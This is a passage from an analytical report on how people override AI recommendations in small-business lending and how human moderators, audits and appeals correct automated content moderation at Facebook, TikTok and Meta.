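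Almost all the benefit came from private firms that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The extra freedom made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private firms that did use social media, probably because the model already had enough public information about them. Where many suppliers competed for a customer, lenders with the slider had more late payments than those without it. Some may have accepted this to win sales. The researchers report that orders grew 68 per cent more among lenders with the slider. This is hard to reconcile with those lenders' unchanged total lending, and the order data included customers' own projections.

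Lenders received the slider at random, so the experiment is good evidence that more discretion can improve lending. Lenders without the slider also departed from recommendations, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than with none. It is weaker evidence about which overrides helped, because Credit2B did not save the slider settings and the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent. They also had not registered their comparisons between types of customer in advance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper. Suppliers also see a customer's orders every month, so they know their customers better than most banks know a new borrower.

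### An AI lender that brought its officers back

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. Loan officers made its lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 per cent, so the AI could no longer offset high risk by charging more. It also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

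Suppose a furniture maker applies for 150,000 yuan. A "customer officer", who brings in borrowers and helps them apply, enters his details. The AI examines these and more than 20,000 other variables, then recommends whether to approve the loan and on what terms. The company assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the furniture maker and the customer officer. She then decides whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and must record her reasons and what she learned in the meeting.

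The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan where the AI had recommended 126,947. They charged 14.51 per cent interest instead of 18.15 and gave borrowers about 25 months to repay instead of 17. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of these loans. According to the company, officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved, so nearly all their overrides of its yes-or-no recommendation favoured the applicant.

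Chen and colleagues estimate that the company earned 13,153 yuan on the average loan and would have earned 12,109 on the AI's terms. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43 per cent of the loans. If every loan counts equally regardless of size, officers added only about 210 yuan for every 100,000 lent.

The researchers had to estimate what the AI's terms would have earned. They assumed that each customer would have borrowed in proportion to the AI's recommended limit and been as likely to default as under the officer's terms. Where the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed that the company would have lent the money to others at its average interest rate. Under these assumptions, an officer who increases a loan gets credit for the extra interest whenever the borrower repays. The researchers found that loan size accounted for most of the difference in profit. Once they allowed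 for size, rate and term, overturning a refusal had no significant effect. The averages are therefore weak evidence that officers were right to approve people the AI had turned down.

A lender can learn more by comparing different kinds of loans, because the same assumptions apply to all of them. The table shows how much more or less officers contributed in certain circumstances than on other loans. The figures are converted from the study's results into yuan per 100,000 yuan lent.

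| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's note mentions support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Note explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Note is among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +370 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Note discusses the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +220 |
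| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 41.1% | −700 |
| Customer officer works in a remote region | 12.6% | −600 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Officer decided on a working day around a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |
| Officer decided during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −230 |

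In one example of soft information from the notes, an officer recorded that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating his family home, and that the work was now complete. A model given only the rising debt could not distinguish this borrower from one whose business was in trouble. Liu (2026), in his discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, points out that earlier researchers had to infer soft information from indirect signs, such as the distance between lender and borrower, while these notes show which facts officers used.

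The result for shared origins is especially credible because the company assigned applications at random. Any extra knowledge an officer had about a borrower from her own town did not make up for her leniency. The figure for remote regions probably reflects weak supervision. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers and check that they don't embellish applications, and they have less opportunity to do this when the journey is long.

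Chen and colleagues treat loans to people with other debts, and requests for documents the AI had already processed, as signs of algorithm aversion. One officer told them, "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But neither sign establishes that aversion was the motive. Borrowers with several loans are hard to assess, and an officer might ask for a financial statement because she suspects the AI misread it, which is what a careful reviewer should do. The lower profits suggest that such checks did not help much here. However, the result for document requests is no longer statistically significant when the researchers consider all the circumstances together.

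The study also has a selective-labels problem, since the company may not keep records of applicants it rejected. A profitable loan also doesn't mean that the borrower could afford it. The company recovers most of what it lends, and its collectors may contact a late payer's relatives and business partners to pressure him. A promise of family support may be valuable to the lender partly for this reason.

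### Overruling at the right moment

An officer with useful knowledge can still make decisions worse if she gives her own opinion the same weight every time. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in *Management Science*, describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) on this habit. In three experiments on predicting demand, people settled on a fixed weighting of their own estimate and the algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

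Suppose the system estimates a 10 per cent risk that a borrower will default, the loan officer estimates 30 per cent, and she always settles halfway, at 20. If she has just learned that the borrower's main customer is bankrupt, 20 is too low, and she should stay near her own figure. If she has only the information the software used, 20 is probably too high. Telling people which inputs the algorithm had used reduced this problem, because they could see whether their own information was new.

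Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied whether loan evaluators saw limited or rich information about applicants, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

In the experiment, loan officers' overrides were more accurate when they could see the main factors behind a recommendation, although they did not disagree much more often. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview with Tian Lu, introduces the officers as having been "encouraged to critically evaluate" recommendations, which suggests they were told to be sceptical, but when asked how the researchers had encouraged disagreement, Lu described showing them these factors.

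According to Lu, overrides worked best when evaluators noticed that the algorithm's output was inconsistent, such as a high-risk rating for an applicant whose steady income and clean payment record it had highlighted. Wang and colleagues found that when evaluators and the algorithm merely differed in how they judged cases, disagreement increased but results did not improve. Beyond a certain point, more disagreement made decisions worse, because the algorithm was already highly accurate and evaluators had few errors to correct but many sound recommendations they could wrongly reject.

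The evaluators' corrections reduced wrongful refusals of creditworthy applicants without a significant increase in defaults, though a small increase is possible. Lu calls the result fairer because a wrongful refusal harms someone who deserved the loan. This is a narrower claim than equal treatment of men and women or of ethnic groups. Lu and Zhang examined gender bias separately in *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had both plentiful information and the machine's explanations showed less gender bias and made more accurate decisions.

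Explanations had a better effect here than in the experiment where a simple explanation made doctors more likely to accept bad advice. In Lu's account, the explanation helped because evaluators could compare it with the file and find a conflict. They can't do this when an explanation merely makes a refusal sound reasonable.

Overrides can also leave average quality unchanged. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks on advice to customers about investing in personal loans, not on decisions about who could borrow. A model drafted the advice and a banker had the final say. The bankers changed the advice considerably without making it better or worse on average, as would happen if their good and bad changes roughly cancelled out.

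The bank's customers then received either the model's advice or the version a banker had finalised. They followed the banker's version more closely, particularly for risky investments, and ended up better off financially. A further group received the banker's version without being told about the AI, and followed it about as closely. Yang and colleagues conclude, with support from an online experiment, that customers found a person's involvement reassuring but did not think it improved the advice. That reassurance can be useful when the advice is good, but a bank can learn little from customers' trust about whether its staff improve the model's output, since a banker who added nothing might have reassured them just as well.

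### How overrides go wrong

Prejudice is the most obvious danger. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German professionals favoured Germans even with the fair system. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines ways of reducing discrimination by AI, considers a lender who sees a warning that the model is unsure about an applicant. The authors worry most about the lender refusing someone the model leans towards approving. If such refusals fall more often on one ethnic group, its members will be worse off than if the model had decided alone. The authors also don't expect approvals that overturn the model to help disadvantaged groups automatically, because the same lender chooses who receives them.

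People sometimes override a system to prevent discrimination. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, with an AI predicting the risk of default. Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed them that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Chan sees this as wilful ignorance, since they avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Bank staff who are offered optional explanations could therefore leave them unopened when reading them might cost the staff money.

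A single bad memory can bias a loan officer against an industry, much as prejudice can against a group of people. The German adviser's colleagues refused a sound customer because of an old default in his industry, which was very little evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of all business borrowers default and restaurants are no riskier than the rest. A bank that has lent to 20 restaurants would still have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one default. Liu's officers lent too little to borrowers with one alarming number in their accounts, which suggests how strongly a vivid fact can affect a judgement. A memory is harder to correct than an alarming number because other people can't see it in the file.

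Pay can lead officers to approve loans that they would otherwise question. At the lender in Zhejiang, a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's approvals as they happened. Officers contributed less to profit when they had fallen behind, which was the case for two in every five loans. Borrowers are unlikely to complain about getting a loan, and the damage appears only when repayments fall due. Pay per contract may also explain part of the software's lead over underwriters in *Rise of the Machines*, the car-loan experiment.

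Tiredness had smaller effects in the Zhejiang data, and the evidence for it is indirect. The busiest hours were 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m. An officer who started at eight may not be exhausted by ten, so haste could explain the morning result just as well. Either one could make an officer accept a poor recommendation as easily as override a good one. A lender could reduce both by spreading applications more evenly over the day.

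### The Earnest settlement

Massachusetts's case against the student-loan company Earnest Operations covered overrides as well as underwriting models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) focuses on the allegation that Earnest failed to reduce the risk of its AI underwriting models harming non-White and non-citizen applicants. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG settles student loan lender AI based fair lending violations* explains that the investigation also covered manual underwriting. Regulators alleged that both the models and the "override processes" lacked appropriate oversight and that Earnest had failed to assess them for discriminatory effects. The law firm Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* also lists manual underwriting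 among the practices that allegedly harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

The more specific allegations concerned the system's rules. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), Earnest had used a three-stage algorithmic process since 2014 that included "knockout rules", which exclude an applicant who fails a single test, and one of these rules concerned immigration status. Earnest also used the Cohort Default Rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans, so defaults by other people from an applicant's college could lower her score.

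According to *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (Ballard Spahr, Consumer Finance Monitor, 2025), Earnest settled while denying the allegations and any breach of the law. It agreed to stop using the immigration rule and the Cohort Default Rate, set up a detailed governance structure and write policies for its use of AI. It must also report regularly on its compliance.

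No court ruled on the allegations, and the published accounts do not accuse any individual underwriter of overriding the system out of prejudice. The complaint about overrides was that nobody supervised them properly. A lender that tests its model for discrimination but never reviews its officers' overrides could face the same complaint. If the model approves equal shares of two groups, and officers then refuse 2 per cent of the approved applicants in one group and 6 per cent in the other, a test of the model alone would not detect the difference.

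### Deciding who may override, and how

The slider experiment supports giving people more freedom to override the system when they have information about borrowers with few public records, but gives little reason to do so for well-documented companies. Competence isn't the only concern, however. The Zhejiang lender could have given a different officer each case that involved a hometown tie, which would have affected one loan in twenty. It could also have had someone independent check applications from remote regions, since an officer's judgement is of limited use if the customer officer has coached the applicant.

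A mistaken override harms different people depending on its direction. If an officer wrongly approves a borrower the system refused, the lender may lose money and the borrower may take on a debt he can't pay, but the mistake will eventually show in the repayment records. If she wrongly refuses someone the system approved, the lender never learns that he would have repaid. This is a good reason to require a second officer's agreement before refusing an applicant against the system's advice. Allowing overrides only in the applicant's favour would prevent prejudiced refusals of people the system had approved, but officers could still overrule refusals only for people like themselves.

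Overrides can also change the amount or price of a loan, as most did in Zhejiang, where officers lent more for longer and charged less. A lender that counts only reversed approvals and refusals would miss these changes. The lender could let officers adjust a loan by up to, say, 10 per cent on their own and require a colleague's approval for anything larger. This limit would reduce the damage from bad overrides, but it would also delay or block the large corrections that a severance payment or a lost contract may justify.

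An officer who overrides the system should write down a fact, its source and why it changes the decision. A colleague can check "The applicant's daughter will help with repayments, and I have spoken to her", but not "Good impression". Officers also need a list of what the system has already considered, so that they don't count the same income twice. Longer notes accompanied better overrides in Zhejiang, but a minimum length would probably produce longer notes without better information. Above all, the lender has to keep a record of each override. Credit2B's slider replaced the recommended figure without saving the change, which left no direct way to check whose adjustments had helped.

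Pay is the hardest of these choices, because each way of correcting it can create another problem. The Zhejiang lender had paid officers a salary and a bonus without explicitly considering loan quality. On 1 July 2024, it began to give equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. In the second half of the year, notes about business prospects and family support were associated with larger gains than before, and the losses linked to hometown ties and remote regions were no longer statistically significant. But lagging behind colleagues, tiredness and what the researchers regard as algorithm aversion did more damage than before.

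Chen and colleagues infer that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on quality. But the company separated its loan-approval department from the one that recruits borrowers at about the same time, so there may be other causes. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025), by contrast, people who estimated Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance. Those participants had no jobs to protect, whereas a loan officer who always agrees with the system may fear that her employer will decide she is unnecessary.

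A bonus based on defaults also needs the right time frame. The late defaults in the car-loan experiment suggest that a 12-month measure could reward an underwriter for loans that were about to fail. An officer whose bonus depends only on defaults can also protect it by refusing every doubtful applicant. A lender could offset this by having a colleague re-examine a random sample of her refusals and counting the results towards her pay.

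## Time, targets and tools in moderators' work

The loan officers in Zhejiang met each borrower for about half an hour and recorded their reasons. Moderators for the largest platforms have often had less than a minute to review a post, and some have lost their jobs because auditors disagreed with them too often. Under such conditions, even a competent moderator with full authority to overrule the software may provide oversight in name only.

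The most detailed figures come from people who worked for Facebook's contractors between 2016 and 2020. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, interviewed several of them for a research centre at New York University. Some were suing Facebook or considering doing so, and Facebook declined to let him visit a site or talk to current moderators. Roberts, Wood and Eadon, in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, interviewed 19 staff in autumn 2020 at a chat platform they call FanBase, which was better resourced and employed its moderators directly.

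### How long a moderator has

Christopher Gray began moderating Facebook posts in Dublin in 2017 for the contractor CPL Resources, after eight days of training. He checked images for pornography and clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", the last of which put a warning over the image. He told Barrett that team leaders expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item, or 600 to 800 items a shift, and that he reviewed 1,000 when the queue backed up. Facebook replied that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed.

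The table converts moderators' reported workloads into the time available for each item. It assumes an eight-hour day without breaks, so the real times were shorter.

| Team | Items a day | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Gray's pornography queue | 600–800 | 36–48 seconds |
| The same queue with a backlog | 1,000 | 29 seconds |
| Valera Zaicev's queue, in Facebook's building | 60–80 | 6–8 minutes |
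| Zaicev's work after a move to CPL's building | 350 | 82 seconds |
| FanBase (500 a week) | 100 | 4.8 minutes |

Some of these differences come from the material being reviewed. A FanBase analyst said he could recognise gore within two seconds, but for a report of extremism he might have to work out what a whole chat room was for. Zaicev handled threats and hate speech from the former Soviet republics in several languages.

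Zaicev's experience comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. He said that quality fell when his target rose more than fourfold, and that moderators in a hurry tended to leave up posts that perhaps should have come down. Users or software had already flagged those posts, so leaving them up meant disagreeing with the flag. Haste can therefore lead to careless disagreement as well as deference. But the move also cut Zaicev off from Facebook's specialists, and Barrett had no error rates for either building. Zaicev's account makes it plausible that the higher target caused errors, but it doesn't show how many.

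Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, acknowledged in November 2018 that moderators decided wrongly in more than one case in ten. Those errors could have come from haste, unclear rules or posts on which careful people would disagree.

### What an accuracy score rewards

Facebook generally set its moderation sites an accuracy goal of 98 per cent. Auditors working for the contractor re-examined moderators' decisions and marked the ones they thought were wrong. They also recorded an error when a moderator correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason from a long menu. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, said CPL told them it was dismissing them because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Those scores were above the average implied by Zuckerberg's estimate, so either the two men were unusually accurate or the auditors were measuring something else.

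The targets measured moderators' agreement with an auditor. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with its eyes closed and an adult's foot pressing on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead, restored the picture and recorded the deletion as an error.

Moderators could dispute such marks, and called doing so "getting your points back". Clifford Jeudy, who worked for the contractor Cognizant in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a moderator marked down on six decisions in every hundred would raise her score from 94 to 98 per cent, so meeting the target could depend on how much time she spent arguing. A former colleague of his said these disputes led to shouting and occasionally fist fights.

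Chance also affects moderators' scores. If auditors check 50 of a moderator's decisions each week and her true accuracy is 98 per cent, she will still fall below the target in about one week in four.

The score does more harm if the auditor's answer follows the software. Suppose an auditor checks 100 decisions by each of two moderators, and the software's recommendation was wrong in ten of each 100. One moderator judges every post correctly, while the other accepts every recommendation without looking. If the auditor also accepts every recommendation, the first moderator scores 90 per cent and the second scores 100.

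Suppose software misjudges 10 per cent of posts, and one moderator corrects every error while another accepts every decision. If an auditor notices only half of the errors, both moderators score 95 per cent. Checking posts takes effort, so the careful moderator's score gives her no reason to keep doing it. She scores higher only if the auditor catches more than half of the errors. A loan officer's bonus can similarly discourage good overrides, but her employer can at least check those overrides against repayments.

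Barrett's interviewees described auditors who made their own, sometimes eccentric, judgements, so this example illustrates a risk rather than Facebook's documented practice. A platform could reduce the risk by hiding both the software's recommendation and the moderator's decision from the auditor.

### Missing context and unfamiliar languages

A moderator also needs to see enough of the case to judge it. FanBase's staff could open an "admin mode" that showed the context and metadata of a reported message. One analyst, Bailey Bishop, said that when she handled a spam report, she looked at the messages, checked that they were what the reporter claimed, and ran any link through a virus checker before banning the user.

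Bishop treated the label on the report as a claim to verify, as a platform would want a moderator to treat an automated flag. But FanBase's labels came from users. A moderator may trust a classifier more than a report from an angry user, or less if she has seen the classifier fail, but Roberts and colleagues did not test this.

FanBase's moderators could also ask for second opinions in a chat channel, and they deleted very large chat rooms only after a colleague had agreed. One discussion about false claims that the 2020 US election had been stolen lasted an hour or two and ended with warnings to individual users. Gray would have been expected to process more than a hundred images in that time.

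These conditions did not make the team neutral. Far-right extremists had earlier used FanBase to plan a violent event, and one employee said that being slightly too strict was better than someone dying and the company ending up in the newspaper. Time and support allow a moderator to think about a case, but her employer's fears may still influence what she decides.

In 2020, Facebook's moderators together understood more than 50 languages, but the platform supported more than 100. They used the company's translation software to review posts in the other languages. A translation can lose important meaning. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) gives the example of the "OK" hand emoji, which signals approval in the United States but is an insult in Brazil.

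According to Barrett, Facebook had at most a few Burmese-speaking moderators during the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, when propaganda against them spread on the platform. Facebook later said it had arranged for more than 100 to be hired. The case is strong evidence that a platform will miss dangerous posts if almost none of its moderators can read them, but it doesn't show how accurate moderators are when they work from translations.

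### Outsourcing

In 2020, about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by other companies. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president in charge, told Barrett that contractors gave the company speakers of dozens of languages, staff in nearly every time zone and the ability to move people quickly in a crisis. Contractors were also cheaper. Reuters had found moderators in Hyderabad starting on about 3,300 dollars a year, while FanBase paid its team an average of 90,000.

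Barrett thinks outsourcing makes decisions worse and recommends that platforms employ moderators themselves and double their number. Zaicev's case supports a narrower conclusion, because his work deteriorated while CPL remained his employer. Specialists in his region had taught him in Facebook's building, but he said the team leaders in CPL's building did not know the slurs, political tensions or extremist groups of the countries he covered. A contractor could provide regional specialists and set a lower target, and a platform could employ moderators directly and still rush them.

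However, outsourcing separates the people who see the errors from those who can fix the rules. FanBase's moderators helped write its policies. At Facebook, Chandra said, contractors rather than the company managed reviewers' daily work. This leaves a moderator who notices a recurring mistake further from anyone who could retrain the classifier.

### Distress and the tools meant to reduce it

Moderators in Dublin described nightmares, insomnia and unwanted memories of killings and abuse. In May 2020, Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay 52 million dollars to settle a class action over moderators' psychological trauma. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in the United States. The contractor Accenture had asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder.

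The effect of this distress on accuracy is less certain. Moderators in Austin told Bloomberg in 2019 that many of their colleagues paid as little attention as possible and listened to music or streamed films while they worked. Someone trying not to look at a video will probably miss the detail that shows it is news reporting and not propaganda, but the interviews didn't measure whether this led to more errors.

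Facebook let moderators blur images, turn them black and white, hide faces and mute the sound. But the upsetting detail these tools hide may be the one a moderator needs to judge the post. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested two of the tools on working reviewers at Google in 2019. Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

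Other tools are meant to make moderators faster. In the 2024 experiment by Agostina Calabrese and her colleagues, professional moderators judged possible hate speech with different kinds of explanation. Generic explanations, which the moderators often ignored, did not change their speed. Structured explanations, which set out the specific elements that make a post hateful, reduced their decision time by 7.4 per cent. For a moderator who spends 40 seconds on each of 700 posts a day, that would save about 35 minutes.

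The benefit depends on whether the platform lets moderators spend those minutes on difficult posts or raises the daily target. Faster decisions also don't necessarily mean better review. A moderator may decide faster because the explanation helps her find the relevant words, or because she finds it convincing and stops looking, as clinicians choosing antidepressants seem to have done when given a simple explanation. A platform could distinguish the two by adding convincing explanations to some wrong labels and checking whether moderators still reject those labels.

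### TikTok's job cuts

Since 2025, TikTok and Meta have been cutting the number of people who do this work. More than 400 trust and safety employees left TikTok's London offices in 2025, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Independent. In July 2026, TikTok announced that it would cut about 300 jobs in Ireland. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported cuts in Singapore and mentioned others in Malaysia and Indonesia. In August, TikTok announced 250 job losses in the United States and the closure of its Nashville office, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026).

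TikTok described the Irish cuts as part of a reorganisation to strengthen its global safety operation, partly through new technology. Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, adds that the company planned to create hundreds of specialist jobs in Dublin and redeploy some of the affected staff. Losing moderators in one country can affect users elsewhere because TikTok distributes posts by language, not region.

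TikTok defended its approach by saying that automated systems had found and deleted 97 per cent of the content it removed between January and April 2026. That figure does not measure the systems' accuracy. Moderators told The Independent that the software mistook hand gestures for guns and marks on walls for blood, and that it missed emoji combinations users had devised to evade it. The moderators had a stake in the outcome, and their examples do not establish an error rate. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that by November dismissed moderators were contesting the move to AI.

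### Meta's plans and its test results

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors over "the next few years" as more advanced AI systems took over. It planned to use the software for repetitive reviews of graphic content and for areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would still make decisions such as whether to report a user to the police. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) notes that Meta did not name the contractors it would cut.

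By June, Meta was saying that AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which attributes the figure to Axios. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90 per cent of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline goes further than this plan, which concerned workload rather than staff.

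In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They complained that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, removes posts it should leave up, and makes it harder for users to reach someone who can correct a mistake (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee had tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré reports instead that half or two-thirds remained, which would mean cuts of half or one-third.

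Meta responded that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 per cent more violations. These gains are much smaller than those it had advertised in March for sexual solicitation, an area where the software evidently performed especially well.

Accuracy can also improve on average while declining in some languages. Suppose human reviewers are equally accurate in every language, and AI makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes than they do in languages that account for 90 per cent of posts, but 50 per cent more in the rest. Overall, AI would make 13 per cent fewer mistakes. Meta and its employees could therefore both be right. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but it presents this as a measure of coverage, not accuracy.

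The comparison also depends on who the human reviewers were. If they were contractors with 40 seconds for each post, the result shows that software can beat rushed reviewers, and giving them more time might have been cheaper or fairer. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says that before deploying a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the reviewers' decisions count as the correct answers, the test has the same weakness as the moderators' accuracy score, because a model loses marks when it is right and the reviewers are wrong.

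There is still a good argument for automating some of this work, because software that recognises copies of a known video can spare moderators the harm of watching the same murder again. But software takes the simple cases first, and HIIG points out that those left for people are often the most complex and distressing. Suppose a queue contains 80 easy posts that need 10 seconds each and 20 hard ones that need 200. The average is 48 seconds. Once software handles the easy posts, the average rises to 200 seconds, and a manager who keeps a target of 48 seconds gives moderators about a quarter of the time they need.

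### The Humboldt Institute's code of conduct

In November 2025, Kettemann and colleagues at the Humboldt Institute proposed ten principles for dividing moderation between people and machines. Several address the conditions described above.

Under the code, a platform would stop automated moderation of a post that shows signs of complexity, such as irony, and send it to a person. The list of signs would be public, and users could point to one when they report a post. Platforms would also give staff a way to pause an automated system, set out who may do so, and document each intervention. If a post might be criminal, software could flag it, but a person would have to make the final decision.

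Under the code, moderators would be trained in the software's logic, human rights and regional culture, and could consult experts on difficult cases. Their screens would blur distressing previews and avoid showing the same material repeatedly. A button would let them correct or question the software's decisions and reach the developers directly, which would address the separation between a contractor's moderators and the people who maintain the classifier. The code also calls for logs of automated and shared decisions, and for human review of users' complaints.

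The complexity rule has the same weakness as other routing rules, because it relies on software to find the complex posts. A classifier that fails to detect sarcasm in a post may not send it to a person. Users' reports could bring some of these missed posts to moderators. If the number of moderators stayed the same, triggers as broad as elections, protests and wars would also leave them less time for each post.

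The code is voluntary, and the published text lists no platform that has adopted it. Its authors consulted German platforms and the German branches of very large ones, and they thank staff of gutefrage.net and nebenan.de by name.

It is also least specific about the pressures moderators described in most detail. It calls for fair pay, limits on working hours during periods of high stress, and psychological support that isn't restricted by daily quotas, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a post and no rule for how auditors calculate accuracy. A platform could install the correction button and still give moderators only 40 seconds to decide whether to press it, then mark them down if the auditor agreed with the software.

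## Appeals, and whether they correct the system

A moderator with 40 seconds for each post will make mistakes, and an appeal is usually the last chance for someone inside the company to correct them. An appeal can fail because the reviewer adopts the earlier decision instead of judging the case afresh. It can also fail because the reviewer reverses the decision but nobody fixes the rule, model or fingerprint that caused the mistake, so the same mistake affects other users.

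### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Bolillo y Pata" ("baton and kick"). Facebook's software removed the cartoon sixteen months later, although it broke none of Facebook's rules. The comment had three views by then, and nobody had reported it.

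According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer mistakenly put the image in a matching bank for material linked to criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to scan posts already online as well as new uploads, which would explain how an old comment could disappear. The software also removed identical copies. Meta told the Board how many but barred it from publishing the number, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its banks.

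Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers reversed 210 of them, or 98 per cent. The comment in the case that reached the Board was one of the few that stayed down on appeal, though Meta changed its reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule against violence and incitement. After the Board selected the case, Meta looked again, found no violation and restored the comment about a month after removing it. It also restored the other copies and cancelled the penalties on the people who had posted them.

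Two safeguards should have prevented this. Two reviewers must agree before an image is added to this type of bank, so either both made the same mistake or the check failed. Meta also had an alert for images in the bank whose removals were often overturned on appeal. It notified an engineering team around the time the comment came down, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later.

The reviewers who handled the appeals mostly judged the cartoon afresh, even though Meta's banks can give reviewers guidance about matched images. But their decisions restored only the posts that had been appealed. If the software had removed 10,000 copies, for example, 210 successful appeals would have left 9,790 down, most of them posted by people who had never appealed.

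Meta could have suspected an error after far fewer than 215 appeals. If 30 per cent of appeals normally succeed and reviewers decide them independently, the chance that the first five appeals against a correctly banked image would all succeed is about 1 in 400. A large bank would still produce some false alarms at that threshold, but each would only require someone to review an image again.

### Meta's changes to its matching banks

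The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not. In this case, it recommended that Meta re-examine banked images that attract many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrong entries, and publish error rates for its banks.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a response last updated in June 2023, Meta said it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against a group of matching images when a small number of appeals succeed and they make up a reasonable share of all the appeals. The pause lasts until someone has reviewed the images again. Harmless images then go into an "ignore" bank, which protects them from future removal. For some established banks, staff already identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours. Meta did not commit to one time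 limit for every bank, because different teams run them under different rules.

It refused to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they could mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about banks in general, but in the cartoon's case the later steps were the appeals and the alert, and neither removed the image from the bank. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the circuit breaker has solved the problem.

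A wrong fingerprint could also affect several companies. CDT (2022), a digital-rights organisation that commented on the case, noted that Meta takes part in an industry database of terrorist-content fingerprints. CDT thought the cartoon was probably in a bank of Meta's own, but was unsure whether Meta kept the two collections separate. If a shared entry were wrong, a successful appeal at one company might not correct it at the others.

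### Photographs of breast cancer symptoms

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's rules expressly allowed this, but a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. The user appealed, and the Board thought it possible that no person had looked at the post even then.

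In the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* case, Meta restored the picture in early December, after the Board had selected the case, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board disagreed, partly because the campaign month was over and the user had lost the chance to take part. It recommended that people be able to appeal automated nudity removals to a human reviewer. It also wanted Meta to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and publish the share it reversed after human review. Such an audit would find mistakes that nobody had appealed.

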